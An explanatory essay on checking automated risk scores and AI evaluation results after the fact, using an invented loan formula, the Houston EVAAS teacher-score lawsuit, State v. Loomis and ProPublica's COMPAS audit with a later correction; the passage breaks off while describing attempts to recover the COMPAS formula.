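# Checking automated risk scores and AI evaluation results after the fact

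## What it takes to check a score afterwards

A risk score is a number or category, computed from data about a person or case, that predicts an outcome such as reoffending or default. Lenders use these scores when deciding whether to grant credit, and courts use them when deciding who stays in custody. AI developers also score their models on sets of test tasks, and use the results to help decide whether to release a model. A system is auditable if someone other than its operator can establish afterwards what it did and whether that was correct.

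An invented loan score shows what such a check involves. The lender takes three inputs: payments missed in the last two years, debt as a percentage of yearly income, and full years in the current job. It publishes its formula,

score = 10 × missed payments + 0.5 × debt − 2 × years in job,

and refuses anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with two missed payments, a debt of 50 percent and six years in the job scores 20 + 25 − 12 = 33 and gets the loan.

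Suppose a clerk types 3 missed payments instead of 2. The score rises to 43 and the lender refuses the loan. A year later, a checker applies the published weights to the stored inputs and also gets 43. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't reveal the clerk's mistake. Only a comparison with a source outside the lender's system, such as the applicant's bank statements, would reveal it.

Suppose now that the clerk enters the correct inputs, but in March the lender installs new software in which a programmer has capped years in the job at two without telling anyone. The applicant scores 20 + 25 − 4 = 41, which again means a refusal. The published weights give 33, so the checker knows that the program departed from the formula. To find out how, the checker needs the version that produced the score. If the record names that version and the lender kept a copy, the checker can run it and trace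 the eight extra points to the cap. If the lender has since repaired the program and kept no version numbers, today's software returns 33 and the checker can't explain the 41.

In the last case, the lender has lost the inputs, and only a refusal letter with the score of 43 survives. The checker cannot work backwards from the score to the inputs, because different inputs can produce the same score. Three missed payments, a debt of 50 percent and six years in the job produce 43, as do two missed payments, the same debt and one year in the job. If the applicant has kept good records, the checker can still show that the score should have been 33, but not whether the clerk or the program was at fault.

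*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the outcomes of such checks into three verdicts. A claim that every case followed a stated rule is contradicted if the records establish one exception, even if other records are missing. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every case and that each one conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Supporting a claim is therefore much harder than contradicting it. A lender who says "we applied our formula correctly throughout March" needs evidence that the records include every case from that month and that the formula was applied correctly in each.

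Zhao illustrates this with a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email sent by its AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). For one email, the mail gateway logged a delivery but the approval server had no record of an approval, which contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. For another, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao also distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. A log is a record, made at the time, of inputs, system version, settings and outputs. Digital signatures can protect its entries against later tampering, but they cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. The auditor needs a second record from a separate source to detect such gaps. In the loan case, the auditor could compare the number of applications on a separately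 run web portal with the number of scores in the lender's log.

### Getting the same number again

Three similar words describe the ways of getting a result a second time. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, defines them for the badges it gives to research papers, and ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* has the short versions:

- **Repeatability**: the same team, with the same set-up, gets the same result again.
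- **Reproducibility**: a different team, using the original materials, gets the same result.
- **Replicability**: a different team, using materials it has developed independently, reaches the same finding.

Older computing papers may use the last two terms the other way round. ACM swapped them in 2020 to match usage elsewhere in science (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020).

The faulty March software illustrates the difference. The lender runs it twice on the same applicant and gets 41 both times, so the result is repeatable. (A language model might not pass this test as easily, because it may answer the same question differently on two runs.) An outside checker runs the lender's program on the lender's data and also gets 41, so the result is reproducible. The checker then writes a new program from the published formula, collects the applicant's details afresh, and gets 33. The result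 does not replicate, and the different score reveals the cap. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, makes the more general point that a second team may get the same wrong answer if it reruns code with an unnoticed error.

The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), since superseded, required results to agree only within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and differences should not change a paper's main claims. Applying such a tolerance to a score with a threshold needs care. If the threshold is 40, a discrepancy of 0.2 is harmless for a score of 33 but can change the decision for a score of 39.9.

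### Validity and explanation

A score is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes this idea from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they cannot observe directly. A lender, for example, cannot observe creditworthiness, so it infers it from missed payments using a chain of assumptions. The score's validity depends on whether those assumptions hold.

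Validity has several parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, summarises Jacobs and Wallach's list of them. Content validity means that a measure covers all relevant aspects of what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity means that it predicts the observable outcomes it should. The loan score has doubtful content validity because it leaves out savings. Suppose also that borrowers with scores under 20 and those with scores between 20 and 39 default at the same rate, 6 in 100. Then the score does not separate good risks from bad among the people who got loans, and it is invalid for that purpose even if every score can be reproduced exactly. Recomputing the scores would not reveal this, because the evidence lies in what borrowers did afterwards. For the applicants the lender refused, that evidence does not exist.

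Evaluation scores for AI models have the same weakness. If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score may largely reflect memorization, even though anyone can recount the correct answers and confirm the total.

Explaining a score is different from making it checkable. In the case of the applicant whose missed payments the clerk mistyped, the lender writes, "The main reason for our decision was your record of missed payments." This is true, since missed payments contributed 30 points and nothing else contributed more than 25. But the letter omits the value the clerk entered, the weights and the threshold, so the applicant cannot recompute the score and has no reason to suspect a typing error. Even the bare line "missed payments: 3" would have given the applicant a figure to check. Conversely, a checker can rerun a model with millions of parameters and confirm its output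 even if no one can explain it.

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) make the same distinction. They define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against standards fixed beforehand, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. They also say that transparency and explanations help the auditor, which seems right as long as nobody mistakes them for the audit itself.

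### What a recomputation needs

The loan example yields a list of materials. Each has its own way of going missing.

| Material | In the loan example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The three values as the clerk entered them, and the papers behind them | Many sets of inputs fit the same score |
| Code or formula | The weighted sum, and the program that carries it out | The checker has nothing to compute with |
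| Parameters | The weights 10, 0.5 and −2; the threshold of 40 | The checker knows the form of the sum but cannot get a number |
| Version | The March software, with its cap | A rerun may use a different program from the one that made the decision |
| Settings | How the program rounds debt and treats a blank field | Two honest runs can fall on opposite sides of 40 |
| Recorded output | The score of 41 and the refusal | The checker has nothing to compare the new number with |
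| Reference data | Everyone else's scores, if the lender reports a rank | The checker can confirm "41" but not "riskier than 80 percent of applicants" |

If a score compares people with each other, checking one person's result requires data on the people they were compared with as well as their own file. This reference data is easy to overlook, and the operator may have good reasons not to hand it over.

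The National Academies recommend much the same list to scientists and add the computing environment: operating system, hardware and the versions of supporting software. For steps that involve chance and cannot be rerun exactly, they ask researchers to keep the intermediate results and outputs too. In several systematic efforts to reproduce published computations, more than half of the attempts failed, mainly because researchers had not given enough detail about the data, code and order of steps. An operator whose score is under dispute has less reason to help than researchers who published their results for others to build on.

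Checking AI agents requires more records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log each tool call, with its parameters and outcome, and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

### Records of the whole process

All the materials in the table concern the computation. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that this is too narrow. When an automated decision goes wrong, they write, the cause often lies outside the model, in the purpose somebody chose for it, a bad assumption in its design, or the way staff use it. An explanation of the model covers none of that. Researchers' focus on explaining models may also lead organisations to overlook the need for other records. Cobbe and colleagues call the result "unwitting opacity", meaning that information is missing because nobody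 thought to record it, not because anyone hid it.

One approach comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The court generally examines whether the official reached the decision properly, for instance by considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the outcome was right. A reviewer can check an automated decision in the same way without understanding how the model works, by looking at which factors the designers selected, which data they trained the model on, what information went in for this decision, and what a human then did with the output.

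Cobbe and colleagues therefore call a decision process reviewable when its operators keep suitable records at four stages. Commissioning includes defining the problem, assessing likely effects and buying the system. Model building runs from data collection to testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and the consequences of each decision, and investigation covers audits and disclosures. When the system is in use, they insist on records of what actually happened, because written procedures tend to differ from daily practice. In the loan example, these records would show why the lender counts years in the job, who picked 40, and whether branch managers routinely approved applicants at 41.

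They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will use them. They do not want organisations to record everything, because storage costs money, large stores of personal data are open to misuse, and too many files can overwhelm a reviewer. They also concede that even a reviewable system may reveal little about an operator's business model or the power that automation gives it.

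The paper argues for this framework from legal precedent and reports no trial of it. The framework's weakness is the word "proportionate", because the organisation that runs the system has to judge what is worth keeping before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. The lender in the example might sensibly have decided that version numbers weren't worth keeping. Under Zhao's scheme, a claim is undecidable if a required field is missing, even if it was reasonable at the time to leave it out.

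### Who checks, and with what access

An internal auditor works for the organisation that built or runs the system and can see almost everything, but outsiders rarely learn the results and, as Verma and colleagues note, tend not to find them credible. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" rather than an audit.

A contracted auditor is an outside firm that the operator hires. Writers disagree on whether to call such a firm a "third party". *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for auditors with no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that others also apply it to hired consultants, and advises looking at the actual arrangements, above all who selects and pays the auditor. A client that controls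 publication can also influence what the public learns about the findings.

Regulatory auditors act for the state, and the law may give them access that nobody else gets. They are less independent, though, when the system they inspect belongs to the state. Staff shortages can also limit them. Raji and colleagues point to a 2022 US bill that proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, because there was not enough capacity for such audits.

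Adversarial auditors are researchers, journalists and campaign groups who test a system without the operator's invitation. They usually arrive after deployment and have little access to data or models. Raji and colleagues observe that such work often does not count as auditing by convention, although it has exposed some of the most serious failures on record.

What an auditor can find depends on access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see code, parameters or internal records. Deeper levels of access let the auditor examine the model's internal workings, or the documents, code and data behind it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who rely on queries alone miss rare failures and cannot examine the parts of a system separately. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency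 to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and see an advantage in it because it lets the auditor test how the system will behave in future.

That advantage is of limited use for checking a past score. An auditor who enters two missed payments, a debt of 50 percent and six years in the job into the lender's repaired software gets the correct score, 33. But this doesn't show why the applicant got 41 in March. To find that out, the auditor needs the March version or the records the lender made when using it.

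## Houston's teacher scores, which nobody outside the vendor could recompute

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District, a public school district in Texas, rated many of its teachers partly on a score calculated by the software company SAS. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its program secret from both the teachers and the district, so neither could recompute the scores as the checker did in the loan example. In 2014 the Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and a group of individual teachers sued the district. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* that Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas signed on 4 May 2017.

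### From test results to a rating

The score came from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). Value-added models use the growth in students' standardized test results to estimate how much their teacher contributed. In outline, EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Dividing the result by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, gave the Teacher Gain Index:

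Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

The index then determined one of five ratings.

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 or more, but less than 2 | Above |
| −1 or more, but less than 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 or more, but less than −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

A hypothetical teacher with an EVAAS score of −4 and a standard error of 2 has an index of −2.00 and is rated "below". If one wrong test result lowers her score to −4.02, her index becomes −2.01 and her rating drops to "well below". A standard error of 1.99 instead of 2 would have the same effect. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and an expert witness for the teachers, compared indexes of −2.01 and −1.99. He saw no meaningful difference between two such teachers, yet they received different ratings.

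The school board's monitoring system used −2.00 as its cutoff for "ineffective" teachers. In 2012 the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether it met that goal. That year the district also made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. Student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and for 30 percent in 2014–15.

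### Attempts to redo the calculation

A Houston teacher who doubted her score had very little information to check it with. The district gave her general guides to the method, a list of the students linked to her, and the share of their instruction she was responsible for. It did not give her the code, the full test results of her past and present students, or the results from students elsewhere in Texas that set the standard of comparison.

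The district told the court that it did not have SAS's code, and it conceded that any teacher who tried to replicate her own score would fail. One witness said, "You can try, but you're not going to come up with the same answers." The district had never verified or audited the scores, or paid anyone else to do so.

Rothstein had much better access. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, the teachers' other expert, describes it in VAMboozled!'s *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*. After months of negotiation over a protective order, SAS let him view its code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco. He still could not reproduce the scores, and said the information the district had provided about the model was "far from sufficient". This account comes from the teachers' side, but the district's concessions support it.

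His failure does not show that SAS made mistakes, because a second calculation can differ from the first either when the first is wrong or when the second team lacks something it needs. The court's opinion identifies no teacher whose score SAS miscalculated. Under Zhao's three verdicts, the claim that a given teacher's score was correct was undecidable.

Even a proven mistake would have been hard to correct. The district explained in an FAQ that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the entire district. It would have to pay for the analysis again, and the rerun could change every other teacher's report.

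When teachers are scored against the average, correcting one teacher's data can change the others' scores. Suppose three teachers' classes improve by 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6, so the teachers score −2, 0 and +2. If someone then discovers that the first class improved by 7 points, the average rises to 7 and the scores become 0, −1 and +1, so the other two teachers each lose a point.

Judge Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's. His phrase may overstate the danger, because in a district with thousands of teachers, one correction would barely move a simple average. He did not report how far scores moved in any rerun. A fault in the program or a batch of wrong test results could affect scores much more.

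### The due process argument

The teachers' successful claim rested on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. It has five premises.

1. A state may not take a person's property without due process of law, and a public job under contract can count as property. The district could end some teachers' "continuing" contracts only for good cause. Other teachers had a protected interest in their jobs until their contracts ran out.
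2. The district's policy posed a realistic threat to those jobs. The union's president named 12 members who had faced termination over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All of them resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any termination proceedings. The district objected that a plaintiff must show an actual loss. The court replied that a threat is enough when plaintiffs seek an injunction and not damages.
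3. A teacher facing dismissal must learn the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, set this standard in 1970.
4. A score can be wrong because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code. The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur.
5. Teachers had no means of finding such a mistake.

A teacher could therefore lose her job because of an error she had no way to detect. But Texas law already gave her a hearing before the district dismissed her, where she could bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence, and that may have been enough due process.

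The court relied on an earlier case about drug tests. In 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dismissed two air traffic controllers, James Banks and Harold Faulkner, after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. Their lawyer asked for the samples to have them tested independently, but the FAA had let the laboratory dispose of them. The FAA argued that the controllers could still question the laboratory's director and challenge its general methods. Judge Williams (1982), in *James Banks and Harold E. Faulkner, Petitioners, v. Federal Aviation Administration*, rejected this argument for the Fifth Circuit, because the director would be a hostile witness and only another laboratory test could effectively show whether someone had mixed up, damaged or mistested the samples. It made no difference that a private company had held the samples. The Fifth Circuit threw out the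 test results and, with no other credible evidence of drug use, reversed the decision that had upheld the dismissals.

Judge Smith agreed with the teachers that *Banks* controlled their case. The test data and the program corresponded to the urine samples, and SAS corresponded to the private laboratory. A teacher could question witnesses about EVAAS in general at a hearing, but she would not learn from this whether her own score was right.

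The judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger than the controllers' in one respect. Drug testing is a routine way to detect a physical substance, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on the same sample. EVAAS used a new and disputed method to measure something intangible, and no outsider could repeat the calculation. Only that last difference affects whether a teacher could check a score. The others concern whether the method was sound, which the court treated elsewhere as a separate question.

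The first of the district's three main replies was that due process did not entitle the teachers to "put SAS out of business" by exposing its trade secrets. Judge Smith accepted that, but answered that the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. Under this remedy, the teachers still don't see the code, but the district has to find a score they can check or stop dismissing people on the basis of scores.

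The district also argued that the Constitution does not require replication "down to the last decimal point". The court pointed out that SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, so an error of one hundredth could change a rating. As with the loan threshold, such an error matters for a teacher at −2.00 but not for one at −4. But the district had not offered teachers an approximate check either.

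The district's last reply was that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer "might or might not consider". A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court had allowed a criminal risk score in sentencing because it was not the deciding factor. Judge Smith did not believe this argument in Houston, given the district's retention goal and its new ground for non-renewal. The record is somewhat mixed. Most teachers rated ineffective between 2011 and 2014 kept their jobs, as 20 to 25 percent left each year, far short of the 85 percent implied by the goal. But the district had sent four teachers letters saying that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them for lack of student progress or low value-added growth.

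### Correct calculation and validity

In a footnote, the court defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own algorithms, with the right data and properly working software. Whether such a score measured a teacher's effectiveness was "a separate question".

The teachers also raised that question, and lost. Rothstein had built a rival value-added model that ranked Houston's teachers quite differently, and he found that EVAAS ratings were particularly volatile from year to year. According to VAMboozled!, teachers of students who were still learning English were less likely to show added value, and it was impossible to tell from the data whether they taught less well or the model was biased against them. Teachers whose students already had unusually high scores rarely did well, apparently because those students had little room to improve on the tests.

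Rothstein also argued that EVAAS's standard errors were too small, which made its scores look more precise than they were. For a teacher with an EVAAS score of −4, a standard error of 1.6 gives an index of −2.5, or "well below". If the standard error should have been 2.5, the index would be −1.6, or "below". Rerunning SAS's program would still give −2.5 and confirm that the score was accurate in the court's sense.

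The court held that such criticisms could not win the case even if they were all true. The legal test required only that the district's method be a rational means to a legitimate end, and governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". Rothstein himself had agreed under questioning that there was pretty good evidence that EVAAS scores correlated with effectiveness, defined as a teacher's impact on test-score growth. Courts in Florida and Tennessee cases had rejected similar challenges to value-added models.

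Two other claims failed. The court held that the rules were not unconstitutionally vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. It also held that the district would not have denied teachers equal protection even if, as they alleged, it had pressed supervisors to bring their classroom ratings into line with EVAAS. *AFT, Houston Federation of Teachers Hail Court Ruling on Flawed Evaluation System* quotes the president of the American Federation of Teachers, the Houston union's national parent, as saying that the algorithm "had no rational meaning", although the court had sided with the district on that point.

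### The settlement and later use of the ruling

In May 2017, Judge Smith refused to grant the district summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial, on the teachers' procedural due process claim. His opinion was not a final judgment for the teachers, and at that stage he had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to them. No trial followed, and one trial-level opinion does not bind other courts.

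The parties settled in October 2017. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores to terminate teachers. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement* specifies that the limit applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The district could therefore return to value-added scores if it found a vendor willing to let teachers check them. The Houston union's president said the district had no such vendor.

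After a separate agreement over the state's teacher appraisal rules, the Texas Education Agency told districts they could still choose any valid measure of student growth, including value-added scores. The constitutional argument also covers only public employees with a protected interest in keeping their jobs, as the labour-law blog OnLabor points out. It doesn't help applicants rejected by a public employer's algorithm or anyone who works for a private company.

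Later courts appear to have made little use of the ruling. One online copy of the opinion, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, lists three cases that cite it. Legal writers have given it more attention. The law review article *Access to Algorithms* cites it among its opening examples, and OnLabor describes it as a ruling that the teachers were deprived of due process, which makes it sound more final than it was. When the Houston union later sued over a new evaluation system, it claimed that the district had broken the Texas Education Code by failing to consult teachers, according to Texas AFT's *Changes in the Works for State's Teacher Evaluation System*.

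Some judges outside the Fifth Circuit have argued against extending *Banks*, the precedent behind the ruling. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019) defended the dismissal of another air traffic controller, Justin Grimsrud, who had tested positive for cocaine and wanted a DNA test of his sample. When a different appeals court declined to rehear his case in 2018, two judges dissented, relying partly on *Banks*. Two others answered that *Banks* predated split samples and that *California v. Trombetta*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, weighed against extending it. In *Trombetta*, the Court let prosecutors use breath test results without keeping the samples, partly because the tests were so accurate that a retest would rarely have helped a defendant. Houston could not easily have relied on that reasoning, because nobody had independently established how often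 SAS's calculations were right.

Under the split-sample rules, the collector divides the urine into two sealed bottles in the employee's presence. If the first tests positive, the employee can have a second certified laboratory test the other, and a negative result from either laboratory counts as a negative test. Grimsrud used this right, and the second laboratory also found cocaine. SAS could have allowed a similar check on EVAAS by licensing its method, under a duty of secrecy, to a second organisation that could recalculate disputed scores from the full test data. Teachers could then have had the calculation checked without SAS publishing its code, although they would still have had to trust the method.

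## COMPAS, a criminal risk score audited from outside

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret, as SAS did with Houston's teacher scores. But the outcome COMPAS predicts, a new arrest, often leaves a public record, so outsiders can test its predictions without the formula. They have had much less success checking whether any one person's score is right.

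### What the judge and the defendant see

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide assessment tool in 2012. The software uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The results go into a presentence report, which both the judge and the defendant receive. Three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, show the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. A separate part of the assessment covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for substance abuse.

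The scores reflect how people with a similar record tend to behave, so they can seem odd for an individual. The department explains that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record.

Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Shortly before ProPublica published *Machine Bias* in 2016, the company gave the journalists the basics of the formula, including that it uses education and employment, but withheld the calculations. In outline, the software computes a raw score and then converts it to the one-to-ten scale by comparing it with the raw scores of a reference population.

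### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His three COMPAS risk scores were all high. The trial judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

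Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Defendants in Wisconsin have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, and they may read the presentence report to correct errors in it. Loomis argued that this right meant little if the report contained a score he could not check. He could see the bars showing his risk scores, but he could not verify or refute the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs.

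The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected this argument. Loomis and the judge had received the same assessment report, so the judge had not sentenced him on information he hadn't seen. It listed 21 questions with their answers, such as the number of earlier arrests (12), and he could have pointed out any mistakes. He could also have used other evidence to argue that the scores were too high.

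This reply covers the inputs but not the calculation. A defendant whose report lists 12 arrests instead of 10 can object, but he can't work out how much lower his score should be. He also can't tell whether the program has a fault, like the hidden cap in the loan example. The list may not have covered every input, either. Its questions concerned criminal history, but according to Northpointe's guide, the scores also make limited use of changeable factors such as substance abuse.

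Loomis also objected that the formula treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS used the same assessment for everyone and then compared men with men and women with women. The formula was secret, so the court could not establish which was true, but it held that using gender was acceptable because it made the predictions more accurate.

The court cited conflicting studies on whether COMPAS predicts well and endorsed none of them. Researchers in New York had found its accuracy satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, though a study published in 2010 was more favourable to the general score than to the violence score. Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of its own population.

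The court let judges continue to consider COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and warn that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and determines scores.
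- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
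- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Loomis lost largely because of what the trial judge said after the sentencing. At a later hearing, the judge said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the COMPAS report. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. The Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight".

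In Houston, by contrast, a low score was a stated ground for ending a teacher's contract, so she could lose her job because of a miscalculation. Loomis's sentence had other stated grounds, and the judge said a wrong score would not have changed it. His statement deserves some caution, because when he ruled out probation he had told Loomis that the risk tools, along with his history, suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". A rule that relies on judges' own accounts of their reasoning is also easy to satisfy, because a sentencing judge can nearly always name other factors.

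Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on its history and accuracy, but the court had refused it over her dissent.

### Testing the predictions against arrests

Two months before the Loomis ruling, journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published an audit that did not require the formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. The journalists got scores from 2013 and 2014 through public records requests, then matched them with court, jail and prison records up to the spring of 2016.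 They had less than black-box access, since they could not enter an invented defendant and see the resulting score.

ProPublica's main two-year sample contained 7,214 people. ProPublica counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk. Barenstein (2019) reran the analysis in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* and reported the counts for black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
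|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on two error rates. The false positive rate, the share of defendants not rearrested who had been labelled higher risk, was 805 ÷ (805 + 990), or 45 percent, for black defendants and 349 ÷ (349 + 1,139), or 23 percent, for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested defendants who had been labelled low risk, was 28 percent for black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. The errors therefore tended to overstate the risk posed by black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

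Northpointe replied that the scores were unbiased because each label implied about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Of the people labelled higher risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were rearrested. Of those labelled low risk, 35 percent of black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants were rearrested. A score is well calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. COMPAS came fairly close on this coarse test, which used only two labels.

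Both sides calculated correctly. The results differ because 51 percent of the black defendants in the sample were rearrested, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants. A hypothetical score that meets Northpointe's standard exactly illustrates the effect. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those labelled higher risk are rearrested, as are 30 percent of those labelled low risk.

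- If 510 people in one group are rearrested, 700 must have the higher-risk label, because 0.6 × 700 + 0.3 × 300 = 510. Of the 490 who are not rearrested, 280 had that label, a false positive rate of 57 percent.
- If 390 people in the other group are rearrested, only 300 can have the label, because 0.6 × 300 + 0.3 × 700 = 390. Of the 610 who are not rearrested, 120 had it, a false positive rate of 20 percent.

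Making the labels equally predictive therefore makes the false positive rates unequal. Barenstein cites mathematical work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that several popular definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Choosing between them depends on whether it matters more that a label means the same thing for everyone or that people who do not reoffend are equally likely to be labeled high risk. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) sided with Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and argued that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

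The counts have limits that apply to both sides. They record arrests, not crimes, so heavier policing of one group would raise its apparent reoffending rate. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records and found errors in 3.75 percent. Above all, the counts cannot show that Northpointe miscalculated anyone's score. The 805 black defendants in the table's second row were not arrested again, but any of their scores may still have been computed correctly.

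### A mistake in the audit

Three years later, Barenstein, a US Federal Trade Commission economist writing in a personal capacity, reported an error in ProPublica's sample. The journalists had criminal records only up to 1 April 2016, so to observe everyone for at least two years, they should have left out anyone screened after 1 April 2014. Of the people screened after that date, they left out only those who had not reoffended.

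If someone screened in October 2014 was arrested again in January 2015, ProPublica kept them in the sample. If they were never arrested again, ProPublica dropped them because it had only 18 months of records on them. As a result, all 998 people in the sample who were screened after the cutoff had reoffended. The sample also included 2,253 people who were screened before the cutoff and reoffended within two years.

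Removing the 998 extra reoffenders lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It does not change the false positive rates, because these are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely change, because the people removed had about the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. The correction therefore does not change ProPublica's central finding.

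The figures Northpointe relied on change more. The share of people labelled higher risk who were rearrested falls from 63 to 55 percent for black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants. The gap grows from about four percentage points to six, which slightly weakens the company's claim that a label meant the same for both groups. Northpointe had used ProPublica's data in its reply without noticing the error, and so had Flores and colleagues.

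Barenstein found the problem by plotting the number of people in the sample by screening date, separately for those who reoffended and those who did not. He could do this because ProPublica had published its data and code. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the problem, since it gives 45.1 percent every time. Barenstein thought it unlikely that Northpointe had made a similar mistake when it built COMPAS, but he could not check because Northpointe's data and model are not public.

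### Working back to the formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula from the Broward scores. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the raw violence score as a weighted sum, in which older people and those first arrested later in life score lower:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

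The guide doesn't give the weights. The last three terms are subscales, each calculated from several questionnaire answers, and the researchers lacked many of those answers. They had eight of the nine inputs for history of violence and three of the five for noncompliance, but none of the twelve for vocation and education. For the general score they had all four inputs on criminal involvement and none of the ten on substance abuse.

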